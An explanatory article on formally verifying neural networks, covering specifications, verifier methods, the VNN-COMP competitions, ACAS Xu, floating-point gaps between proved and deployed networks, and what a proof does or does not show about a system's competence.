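# Verifying that a learned system meets a formal specification, and what that shows about its competence

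## From a proved specification to a claim of competence

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a written requirement. A requirement stated in logic is called a formal specification. Computer scientists developed formal verification for programs that people write. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and to programs that language models write. A verifier, a program that tries to construct such proofs, can sometimes show that a learned system gives an acceptable output for every input in an infinite set.

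A proof that a network always returns the right answer does not by itself show that the network knows how to do the task, though that conclusion seems natural. The proof covers only the network's outputs, while the conclusion is about whatever produces them. Drawing it therefore requires several further assumptions, each of which can be false even when the proof is valid.

### A trained network as a function

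Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a feed-forward neural network as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and applies a simple function to the results. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases. Once training stops, they determine exactly one output for each input, so a mathematician can prove things about the network as about any other function.

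Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the simple function in each layer. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, which can be written as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

A very small task is enough to illustrate most of what follows: given two numbers x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, return the larger. The network

x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

does this exactly. If x1 is the larger, the ReLU unit outputs the difference x1 − x2, and adding x2 gives x1. Otherwise the unit outputs 0 and the result is x2. With inputs 0.8 and 0.3 the network computes 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and with the inputs swapped it computes 0.8 + 0 = 0.8. Bollig, whose lecture notes contain a version of this network that works for all real numbers, remarks that finding a maximum is not a typical job for machine learning, since there is no hidden pattern to discover. The example is useful because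 a reader can check everything about it by hand.

Learned networks are rarely so transparent. Bollig presents a second network with the same structure but with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to approximate the maximum of its inputs, but three outputs are not enough to establish what it computes, and reading the weights is not much help.

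### Preconditions and postconditions

The standard form of a specification goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. The precondition P defines which inputs the specification covers, and the postcondition R defines which results are acceptable. A system meets the specification if its output satisfies R for every input that P allows.

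For the maximum task the precondition is that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1. Writing y for the output, one possible postcondition is:

- **Weak specification:** y is at least x1, and y is at least x2.

The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) meets it. So does a system that ignores its inputs and always outputs 1, since no covered input exceeds 1. Adding a clause excludes that system:

- **Strong specification:** y is at least x1, y is at least x2, and y equals x1 or x2.

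An output that is one of the two inputs and no smaller than either must be the larger one, so this specification allows exactly one output for each input. Bollig formalises the maximum in the same way. Under a rule in Hoare's original system, proving a postcondition also proves everything it implies, so anything that meets the strong specification also meets the weak one.

On all inputs between 0 and 1, Bollig's untidy network meets the weak specification but violates the strong one. A case-by-case analysis of its weights shows that its output always exceeds the larger input by at least 0.06 and at most 0.15. A verifier could therefore correctly report the weak specification as "proved" even though the network never returns the maximum on these inputs.

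The worked example in Hoare's 1969 paper is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The proof establishes that the quotient and remainder combine to give x and that the remainder is smaller than y. Hoare described this as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for the program's correctness. The notation covers only runs that finish. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, and the proved statement remains true because the program never reaches the point where it would apply. A feed-forward network does not have this particular problem, since it produces an output after a fixed number of steps.

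For most tasks that people train networks to do, nobody can write the strong specification. Bollig gives the example of a classifier that sorts pictures of animals. It is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but stating mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Researchers specify partial properties instead. One is robustness, which requires that small changes to a given image do not change the classifier's answer. Another is a form of fairness, which requires that a loan decision does not vary with the applicant's gender or ethnicity. A network can satisfy such properties and still classify animals or assess borrowers poorly.

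### Proof and testing

People usually gain confidence in a system by testing it. Hoare described programmers who run a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases, fix what goes wrong, and then believe that it will always work. But tests can reveal errors and cannot show that there are none, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* traces to Edsger Dijkstra. Testers try only finitely many inputs, and the program may fail on one they haven't tried.

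In the maximum task, three extra ReLU units are enough to add a spike to the output of x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) whenever x1 falls within a strip one millionth wide. The altered network is wrong only inside the strip, so a thousand random tests would miss the fault about 999 times in 1,000. A proof has to cover every input, including those in the strip. The proof for the unaltered network does this with the two cases given earlier, x1 larger than x2 and x1 not larger, because every pair of numbers falls under one or the other.

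*Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) draws the same distinction between the methods. A single counterexample can refute a claim about all inputs, but tests can establish the claim only if the tester can try every case, which requires a finite set of inputs and a system without memory. Bollig proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network satisfies a property expressible in linear arithmetic, and the strong specification of the maximum is such a property. Sifakis's further claim that neural networks can only be tested, not verified, was therefore too strong. Bollig warns, however, that networks can have millions of parameters and that a useful method has to handle networks of that size. A large technical literature describes how verifiers try to do so.

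### Competence and performance

The distinction between what a system does and what it knows comes from linguistics. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, called a speaker's knowledge of a language "competence" and the use of that language in concrete situations "performance". People often abandon sentences, change their plan halfway through, or lose track of a long clause, but none of this shows that they don't know the grammar. Linguists, like children learning to speak, have to use performance to infer the system of rules that the speaker has mastered.

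The word "competence" is a little misleading here. Higginbotham (1982), in *Noam Chomsky's Linguistic Theory*, thought it an unfortunate choice because it suggests a skill, with performance as a less than ideal exercise of it. Chomsky meant to contrast knowledge with a repertoire of behaviour. A proof about a network describes its whole repertoire on the covered inputs, including inputs that nobody will ever try, so it goes well beyond any record of actual use. But Chomsky counted dispositions to respond, along with observed use, as possible evidence about the underlying mental reality and not as that reality itself. By that standard, even a complete account of a system's outputs is still an account of performance.

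Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machine learning. Firestone describes competence as the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity, and is mainly concerned with failures that hide it. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they look longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall but lack the motor control to show it. A machine may likewise fail because its designers gave it only a fixed list of possible answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model cannot answer a test of reasoning about false beliefs in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations.

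A proof that a system behaves correctly raises the opposite worry, that it may succeed without the relevant competence. Firestone mentions this as the more familiar of the two problems, noting that people and machines can perform alike for different underlying reasons. *Just aware enough* (2026), on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, also allows that a system can succeed without the competence.

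How serious the worry is depends on what competence is, and recent writers disagree about that. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a discussion of whether language models have minds, defines competence as the internal representations and inferences that go with a task. A proof about outputs establishes little about these. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) equates competence with having a capability, and draws on Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A proof that a system succeeds on every relevant input seems to come much closer to establishing competence in this sense. It may still fall short, because *Just aware enough* reads Harding and Sharadin as also requiring that the success not be a coincidence, which excludes memorised answers and tricks that exploit the test. Both views fit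 a broader definition of competence as the underlying ability or knowledge that explains a system's correct performance.

### The inference in five premises

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network meets a specification, and someone concludes from this that the network is competent at finding the larger of two numbers. The inference needs five premises besides the proof.

1. **The proof holds of the system that runs.** This is false if rounding, a faulty compiler or a hardware fault makes the running system return an output different from that of the function in the proof.
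2. **The specification rules out wrong behaviour.** This is false if a system that plainly does not do the task also meets the specification, as the constant 1 meets the weak specification of the maximum.
3. **The specification matches what its author or user meant.** This is false if, for instance, the user wanted to know which of the two numbers is larger and the formula describes only the value of the larger one.
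4. **The specification covers the inputs on which the system would exercise the competence.** This is false if people go on to use the network on numbers outside the range from 0 to 1, about which the proof gives no information.
5. **Correct behaviour on those inputs is enough for competence.** This is false if a system could return every right answer and still lack the underlying ability, perhaps because it merely looks each answer up in a stored table.

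Bollig's untidy network shows how premise 4 can fail. On inputs between 0 and 1, its output is never below either number, but given 4 and 93 it returns 92.79, which is below 93. The table in premise 5 need not be large, since 10,201 entries cover every pair of two-decimal inputs between 0 and 1.

Either of premises 2 and 3 can hold without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A specification that requires the smaller of the two numbers allows exactly one output for each input, so it leaves a system no latitude, but it is the wrong specification for someone who wanted the larger. For someone who only needs an upper bound on both numbers, the weak specification is the right one, and a system that always outputs 1 meets that need without showing that it can find a maximum.

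Some of these premises are nearly as old as the study of computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alan Turing distinguished two kinds of error in 1950. In an error of functioning, a machine fails to carry out its instructions. In an error of conclusion, it carries them out but still does not do what it was supposed to do. Errors of functioning threaten premise 1, and errors of conclusion can arise where premise 3 fails. Hoare similarly made confidence in a proved program depend on whether the user's intentions can be described rigorously and whether the compiler and hardware conform to the axioms of the proof.

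Hoare did not need premise 5. Someone who uses a division program wants correct quotients, and if the program produces them, it doesn't matter whether anything in the machine amounts to knowing how to divide. The first four premises are also enough for relying on a learned system in this way, if "the competence" in premise 4 means only the task people use the system for. Crediting the system with knowledge or ability also requires premise 5.

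## How a neural network is proved to meet a specification

All five premises assume a valid proof. To find one, a verifier checks whether any input satisfies the precondition while the network's output violates the postcondition. If no such input exists, the network meets the specification. To prove that the maximum network's output y is at least x1, for example, the verifier checks whether any x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 make x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) smaller than x1.

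A verifier returns one of three results. "Proved" means that no covered input violates the postcondition. "Counterexample" comes with a specific input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the network. "Unknown" means that the verifier could not determine whether the property is true, because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse.

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and complete if it proves every true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. The fast methods are sound but incomplete. Exact methods are both sound and complete but can take far too long, so the best current tools combine fast and exact methods.

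### Bounds from intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In the maximum network, x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1], so their difference z = x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU(z) then lies in [0, 1], and the output y = x2 + ReLU(z) lies in [0, 2]. This range is correct but too wide, since the larger input never exceeds 1.

Proving that y is at least x1 means proving that y − x1 is never negative. Substituting the formula for y gives

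y − x1 = x2 + ReLU(z) − x1 = ReLU(z) − z.

With ReLU(z) in [0, 1] and z in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts ReLU(z) − z in [−1, 2]. This range includes negative numbers, so the result is "unknown", although the property is true. The lower bound would require ReLU(z) = 0 and z = 1 at the same time, which is impossible because ReLU(1) = 1. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent. In a deep network, the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

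The other half of the weak specification, that y is at least x2, is easy to prove because y − x2 equals ReLU(z), which is never negative.

### Bounds from straight lines

Tighter methods keep track of how each quantity depends on earlier ones. Linear relaxation does this by enclosing the bent graph of each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1:

- ReLU(z) ≥ 0
- ReLU(z) ≥ z
- ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

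The three lines form a triangle around the graph. Subtracting z from both sides of the second inequality gives ReLU(z) − z ≥ 0, which proves the property.

To save time, many verifiers keep only one lower line for each ReLU, of the form αz with α between 0 and 1. The lower bound on ReLU(z) − z is then α − 1, so α = 1 proves that y is at least x1 and α = 0 does not. To prove that y is at least x2, α = 0 works and α = 1 does not. α,β-CROWN therefore uses gradient ascent to adjust the slopes to the property being proved, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

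Zonotopes lie between intervals and full linear relaxation. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Because quantities share unknowns, weighted sums lose no information, and only the ReLUs need approximating. In the example, a standard zonotope approximation places ReLU(z) between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, which bounds ReLU(z) − z by [−0.5, 1]. This bound is better than the one from intervals but still doesn't prove the property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) credits Gehr and colleagues with the first use of zonotopes on neural networks, in 2018. The number of unknowns grows as the analysis proceeds, and the textbook recommends dropping some of them to keep verification fast.

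None of these methods can prove the strong specification. Its extra clause requires y to equal x1 or x2, so a proof must also rule out outputs larger than both. The triangle allows such outputs. For example, when both inputs are 0.5, z = 0, and the triangle includes a point where the ReLU outputs 0.25, which gives y = 0.75, although the real network returns 0.5. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph, so no better choice of lines can remove this false counterexample.

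### Exact encodings and case splits

An exact method has to represent the bend itself. A mixed-integer encoding writes r for the output of the ReLU and adds a variable a that may only be 0 or 1:

- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z
- r ≤ a and r ≤ z + 1 − a

If a is 1, these inequalities force r = z, and if a is 0, they force r = 0, which are the two pieces of the ReLU. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities would describe the triangle again, so the gain in precision comes entirely from restricting a to 0 or 1. A solver can then search for values that satisfy all the inequalities and violate the specification. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which look for numbers that satisfy a logical formula, can instead accept the two cases written as an either/or.

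For the maximum network there are only two choices. Where z is at least 0, ReLU(z) = z, so y equals x1 and y − x1 is exactly 0. Where z is at most 0, ReLU(z) = 0, so y equals x2 and y − x1 = −z, which lies in [0, 1]. Together these cases prove the strong specification. For the clause that y is at least x1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bound on y − x1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] | Unknown |
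| Zonotope | [−0.5, 1] | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation, best lower line | [0, 1] | Proved |
| Split at z = 0 | 0 on one branch, [0, 1] on the other | Proved |

The split works because it makes the ReLU linear, which lets the two occurrences of z cancel. Cutting the inputs into smaller boxes would not be enough alone if we used plain intervals. On a box where z is positive and varies by 0.01, plain intervals give a lower bound of −0.01, and smaller boxes bring the bound closer to 0 without reaching it.

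Branch and bound applies the same idea to large networks. The verifier first computes bounds that take little compute and cover the whole input region. If these prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradients towards a violation. If it finds none, it picks a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and repeats the procedure on each. Many ReLUs, called stable, need no split because the bounds already show that their input never changes sign in the region. In the worst case the verifier continues until it has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input. The network is then linear on each piece, and linear programming can settle the question exactly.

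### Why the problem is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here means running the network on a proposed counterexample. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated efficiently into it. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all cases of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

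The proof that verification is hard encodes a problem already known to be hard, such as 3-SAT, in a ReLU network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A or B or not C". Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) then outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true, so the network can use such units to count violated clauses. A second group of units computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for every input x between 0 and 1. This is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so the specification can exclude values in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes both the number of violated clauses and every x − ReLU(2x − 1) zero would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

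Verifying a network with n ReLUs may require solving 2^n linear subproblems in the worst case, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10^90. Actual queries are often much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 competition properties of VGG-16, even though that image classifier has 138 million parameters. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, but others let all 150,528 input values vary.

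### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known early case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

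Certifiers of earlier systems had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, among other methods. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks and built a verifier, Reluplex, to check the prototypes. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first allows pairs of values that no ReLU would produce. It then repairs these pairs one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing its pair five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often produced bounds that determined which case applied to each of the others.

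On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex found all the solutions. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general SMT solvers managed more than two. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the kind an aircraft engineer might want. The numbers below count networks:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
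| 2. In similar conditions, clear of conflict is never the worst-scoring advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. With the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The same requirement in a second set of head-on situations | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
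| 8. With large vertical separation after weak left, the advisory is clear of conflict or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Other consistency checks, each on one network | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about four and a half days and 1.5 million case splits in total, or roughly 37,000 splits per network. The refutations of property 2 were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which Katz and colleagues report was acceptable even with a distant intruder, so the specification was at fault. Katz and colleagues also noted that Reluplex could not guarantee soundness because it used floating-point arithmetic.

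ACAS Xu has since become a routine benchmark. The 2026 competition included 186 queries about the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled them all, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe that year's competition, which had 25 benchmarks and eight teams, one of which withdrew. The networks ranged from one with about 100 parameters to VGG-16. The 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 3,618 queries about 553 networks.

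α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main track of the 2026 competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage overstates what verifiers can do with an arbitrary network, because the entrants choose the main benchmarks by vote and may tune their tools to them, and nearly a third of the queries concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, settled 46%.

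Image classifiers trained to be easy to certify provide a harder test. In one 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries about six such networks, and it failed to settle 2,994 of them. On one set of small colour images, widening the network raised the share of unsettled queries from 6.6% to 14.3%.

Benchmark designers also simplify many networks to make them easier to verify. A benchmark on database software uses one larger network in place of a tree of small ones, because verifiers could not handle the step that chooses between branches. Another uses a version of the object detector YOLO with a much smaller core. A proof about the simplified network does not carry over to the original system.

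### Wrong answers

The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query in advance. If two tools give conflicting results, the one reporting a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. A result of "proved" is accepted unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150.

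Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 incurred such penalties. Agate had the most, 955, and its author traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58. These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't show how often a tool wrongly declared a property proved. α,β-CROWN had one penalty, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual searches miss them.

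One entrant, SobolBox, estimates a network's range from sampled inputs, so its author describes its "proved" results as high-confidence but unsound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was produced in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. It settled 3,108 queries in the main track without a penalty, which is good evidence that it works but does not prove that it is sound.

Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such a proof would serve as a certificate, a guarantee with evidence that others can check. The competition currently requires such evidence only for counterexamples.

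### Which properties verifiers prove

Most of the queries concern local robustness. The precondition takes one image and allows each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. The postcondition requires the score of the original class to remain above every other score. ε is typically 1/255 or 2/255, one or two steps on the usual brightness scale. Each proof covers infinitely many variations of the image, but all of them are close to the original.

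Researchers summarise many such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One network in the 2026 benchmark on certified training classified 83.5% of its test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

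Other properties bound the output directly. For networks that help run databases, the specification limits the prediction error or requires a larger input to produce a larger output. For a power grid, it limits how far a predicted solution may violate physical and engineering constraints. A few specifications cover the whole range of situations a controller might face, but the networks in the benchmark that contains them have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs. Three tools settled all 12 of the benchmark's queries, finding counterexamples for half of them.

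Since 2026, the competition's standard language has been able to express properties that compare two runs of a network. Four tools used the new version to refute all 50 monotonicity properties in a benchmark based on ACAS Xu. Other work, such as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), aims to verify robustness across all inputs rather than around chosen ones.

### Transformers

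Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because they multiply internal quantities and use smoothly curved functions rather than functions with a single bend. The competition includes two small transformers that classify images. They have two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Both classify about 60% of images correctly.

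α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of 200 queries about these two networks with ε = 1/255. ACT reported proving all 200, but nobody has independently confirmed that result. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining set may fail to expose unsound verifiers. In a different benchmark, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight properties that other tools refuted.

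Language models mostly appear in the competition indirectly. In the sentence-classification benchmark, a language model converts each sentence and several paraphrases of it into points with 30 coordinates. The verifier then checks whether a small separate classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points. The top two tools proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662, but the proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model.

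*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to all of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to check that the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numerical representation of the input text changes very slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. The bounds depend on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers adopted after a factor of 1.5 produced false guarantees. They found no errors with the larger factor in 450 checks across GPT-2 and a smaller model, but because they chose it by experiment, the bounds are well-tested estimates rather than proven limits.

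## Whether the proof holds for the system that runs

A verifier analyses a mathematical function, but the people who rely on its proof use a machine that computes the function with particular hardware, software and arithmetic. The first premise requires the proof to hold for that machine, even if it differs from the function. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this gap long before anyone verified a neural network.

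### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In *Program verification* (Communications of the ACM, 1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he called causal models of those structures. Deduction can establish what an algorithm does, but a running program is a physical process, and Fetzer held that nobody can know the properties of a physical process without relying on experience. He concluded that verification could not be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, even in theory.

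In an angry reply to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) objected that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since work on verification did not aim at an absolute guarantee of what hardware would do. They added that he seemed unaware of existing proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that compilers and hardware are also physical when they run. He distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from "relative" verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

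McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, accepted much of this argument but not its conclusion. Like Hoare, he accepted that the compiler, the machine or the specification may still be wrong after a program is proved correct, and he added that the machine's manual and the proof checker may contain errors too. He thought we would be much better off if programs usually failed because of machine errors. For programs that act on the world, he distinguished specifications of what the program outputs from specifications of what happens as a result. A program that directs aircraft landings can be proved to send the right instructions for the inputs it receives. Whether the aircraft land safely also depends on sensors, radios and pilots, so proving that they will requires a theory of how those behave. On this view, verification is a branch of applied mathematics, with the same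 philosophical problems as any other branch. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted this description.

Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, refutes the bare claim that verifying real programs is impossible, but not Fetzer's claim that verification cannot guarantee a program's performance. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that the program meets it. But such a specification permits every behaviour, including a crash, so the proof guarantees nothing about performance.

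The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Duncan the view that a program is itself a specification for the machine that runs it. This view makes the dispute easier to settle. A proof shows that the program meets the original specification, but other evidence is needed to show that the machine does what the program specifies, and the quality of that evidence varies from system to system.

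### Rounding and the order of addition

Verifiers usually treat a network's weights and inputs as real numbers. Deployed networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits and round off the rest. The double-precision format keeps 53 digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, but just above that only the even ones, so 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. A computer working from left to right therefore gets:

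- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

With real numbers the order makes no difference, and both sums are 1.

Rounding can also make the maximum network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) return a wrong answer. If x1 = 1/2 + 2^−53 and x2 = 2^−54, both of which double precision stores exactly, their difference is 1/2 + 2^−54. This lies halfway between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 1/2. Adding x2 gives 1/2 + 2^−54 again, so the network returns 1/2, which is less than x1 and equal to neither input. The double-precision version therefore violates even the weak specification, although the function over the real numbers provably meets the strong one.

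The violation is about 10^−16, too small to matter to almost anyone who wants a maximum. Classifiers are more vulnerable to such errors, because a tiny error can change the label computed from the scores when two of them are nearly equal.

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap. Rounding causes only part of this gap. Processors that add numbers in parallel may combine them in a different order each time. Software may choose among several algorithms for the same layer at run time, or merge layers to save time. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not record the order of operations, so one file can correspond to many slightly different functions.

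Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to robustness proofs. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour images with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in principle. They adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched the permitted variations of that image for one that the running network misclassified. They found such images for several implementations of the same network, but had to search separately for each because the rounding errors differed. Because they altered the images in this way, the experiment doesn't show how often unaltered images have this problem.

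### Theoretical and practical soundness

Some verifiers round their own calculations outwards so that their bounds are sure to contain the exact result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that this does not guarantee that a proof holds for the deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network over the real numbers, and practically sound if its proofs hold for every output that the deployed network could produce.

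The sum above shows how a computer's output can fall outside the range a verifier calculates. Suppose a verifier using intervals adds the numbers in the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. No step needs rounding, so its interval contains only the exact answer, 1. A computer that calculates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 outputs 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that if the computer may add in any order, this failure occurs for some sum and some order chosen by the verifier. Their proof covers intervals and zonotopes, and they argue that methods based on linear bounds have the same problem. If the deployed network always uses one known order, an interval method that follows the same order and rounding rules is practically sound. If the order is unknown, the verifier would need to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and they suspect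 that the general problem is NP-hard.

They then built classifiers of handwritten digits whose behaviour depends on where they run. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on a graphics processor, switched between the same two figures depending on whether it handled ten images at a time or one. A practically sound verifier should refuse to certify such networks as robust. Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a component of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, on four of the networks:

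| Verifiers | Sensitive to precision | Sensitive to order, easy | Sensitive to order, harder | Sensitive to order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the "harder" column to luck, since these verifiers may happen to use wider intervals or a different order.

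No verifier passed every test, so none is practically sound. How much this matters depends on where the network came from. Training is unlikely to accidentally produce weights that magnify a rounding error into a wrong answer on nearly every image. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran it. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can list every order in which a complex system might carry out the arithmetic. Their argument is strongest for a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network. For a developer who trained the network, the more likely danger is a borderline image of the kind Jia and Rinard found.

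A verifier could allow for rounding in every order of addition at once, but its bounds would be less precise. When a computer adds n numbers in double precision, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2^−53 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 2^53, 1 and −2^53, this limit is about 4, so the verifier would no longer report that the result must be 1. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the limit is about 10^−10 in double precision and about 0.06 in single precision, the usual format for neural networks. These allowances build up from layer to layer, so a verifier that included them would return "unknown" more often.

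### Faults in a certifier

The verifier is also a program, and it can depart from the method its designers proved sound on paper. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found several such faults in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier computes a limit L on how fast the difference between two scores can change as the input changes. If the top score leads every other score by more than ε × L, no input change up to size ε can alter which score is highest.

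When all the scores are equal, the lead is zero and the test should fail. The implementation instead certified every such output as robust, for any ε. Inputs with equal scores are among the least robust, because they lie on the boundary between classes, where the slightest change may alter the answer. Tobler and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows a network's weights can search for such inputs, and found some for networks trained on three standard image datasets.

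Another fault made the computed limits far too small. Tobler and colleagues rescaled two layers of a digit classifier, leaving its true limits almost unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. The researchers constructed counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images. Unlike failures that arise only in deployment, these certificates were false even for the network over the real numbers, so there was no valid proof to carry over under the first premise.

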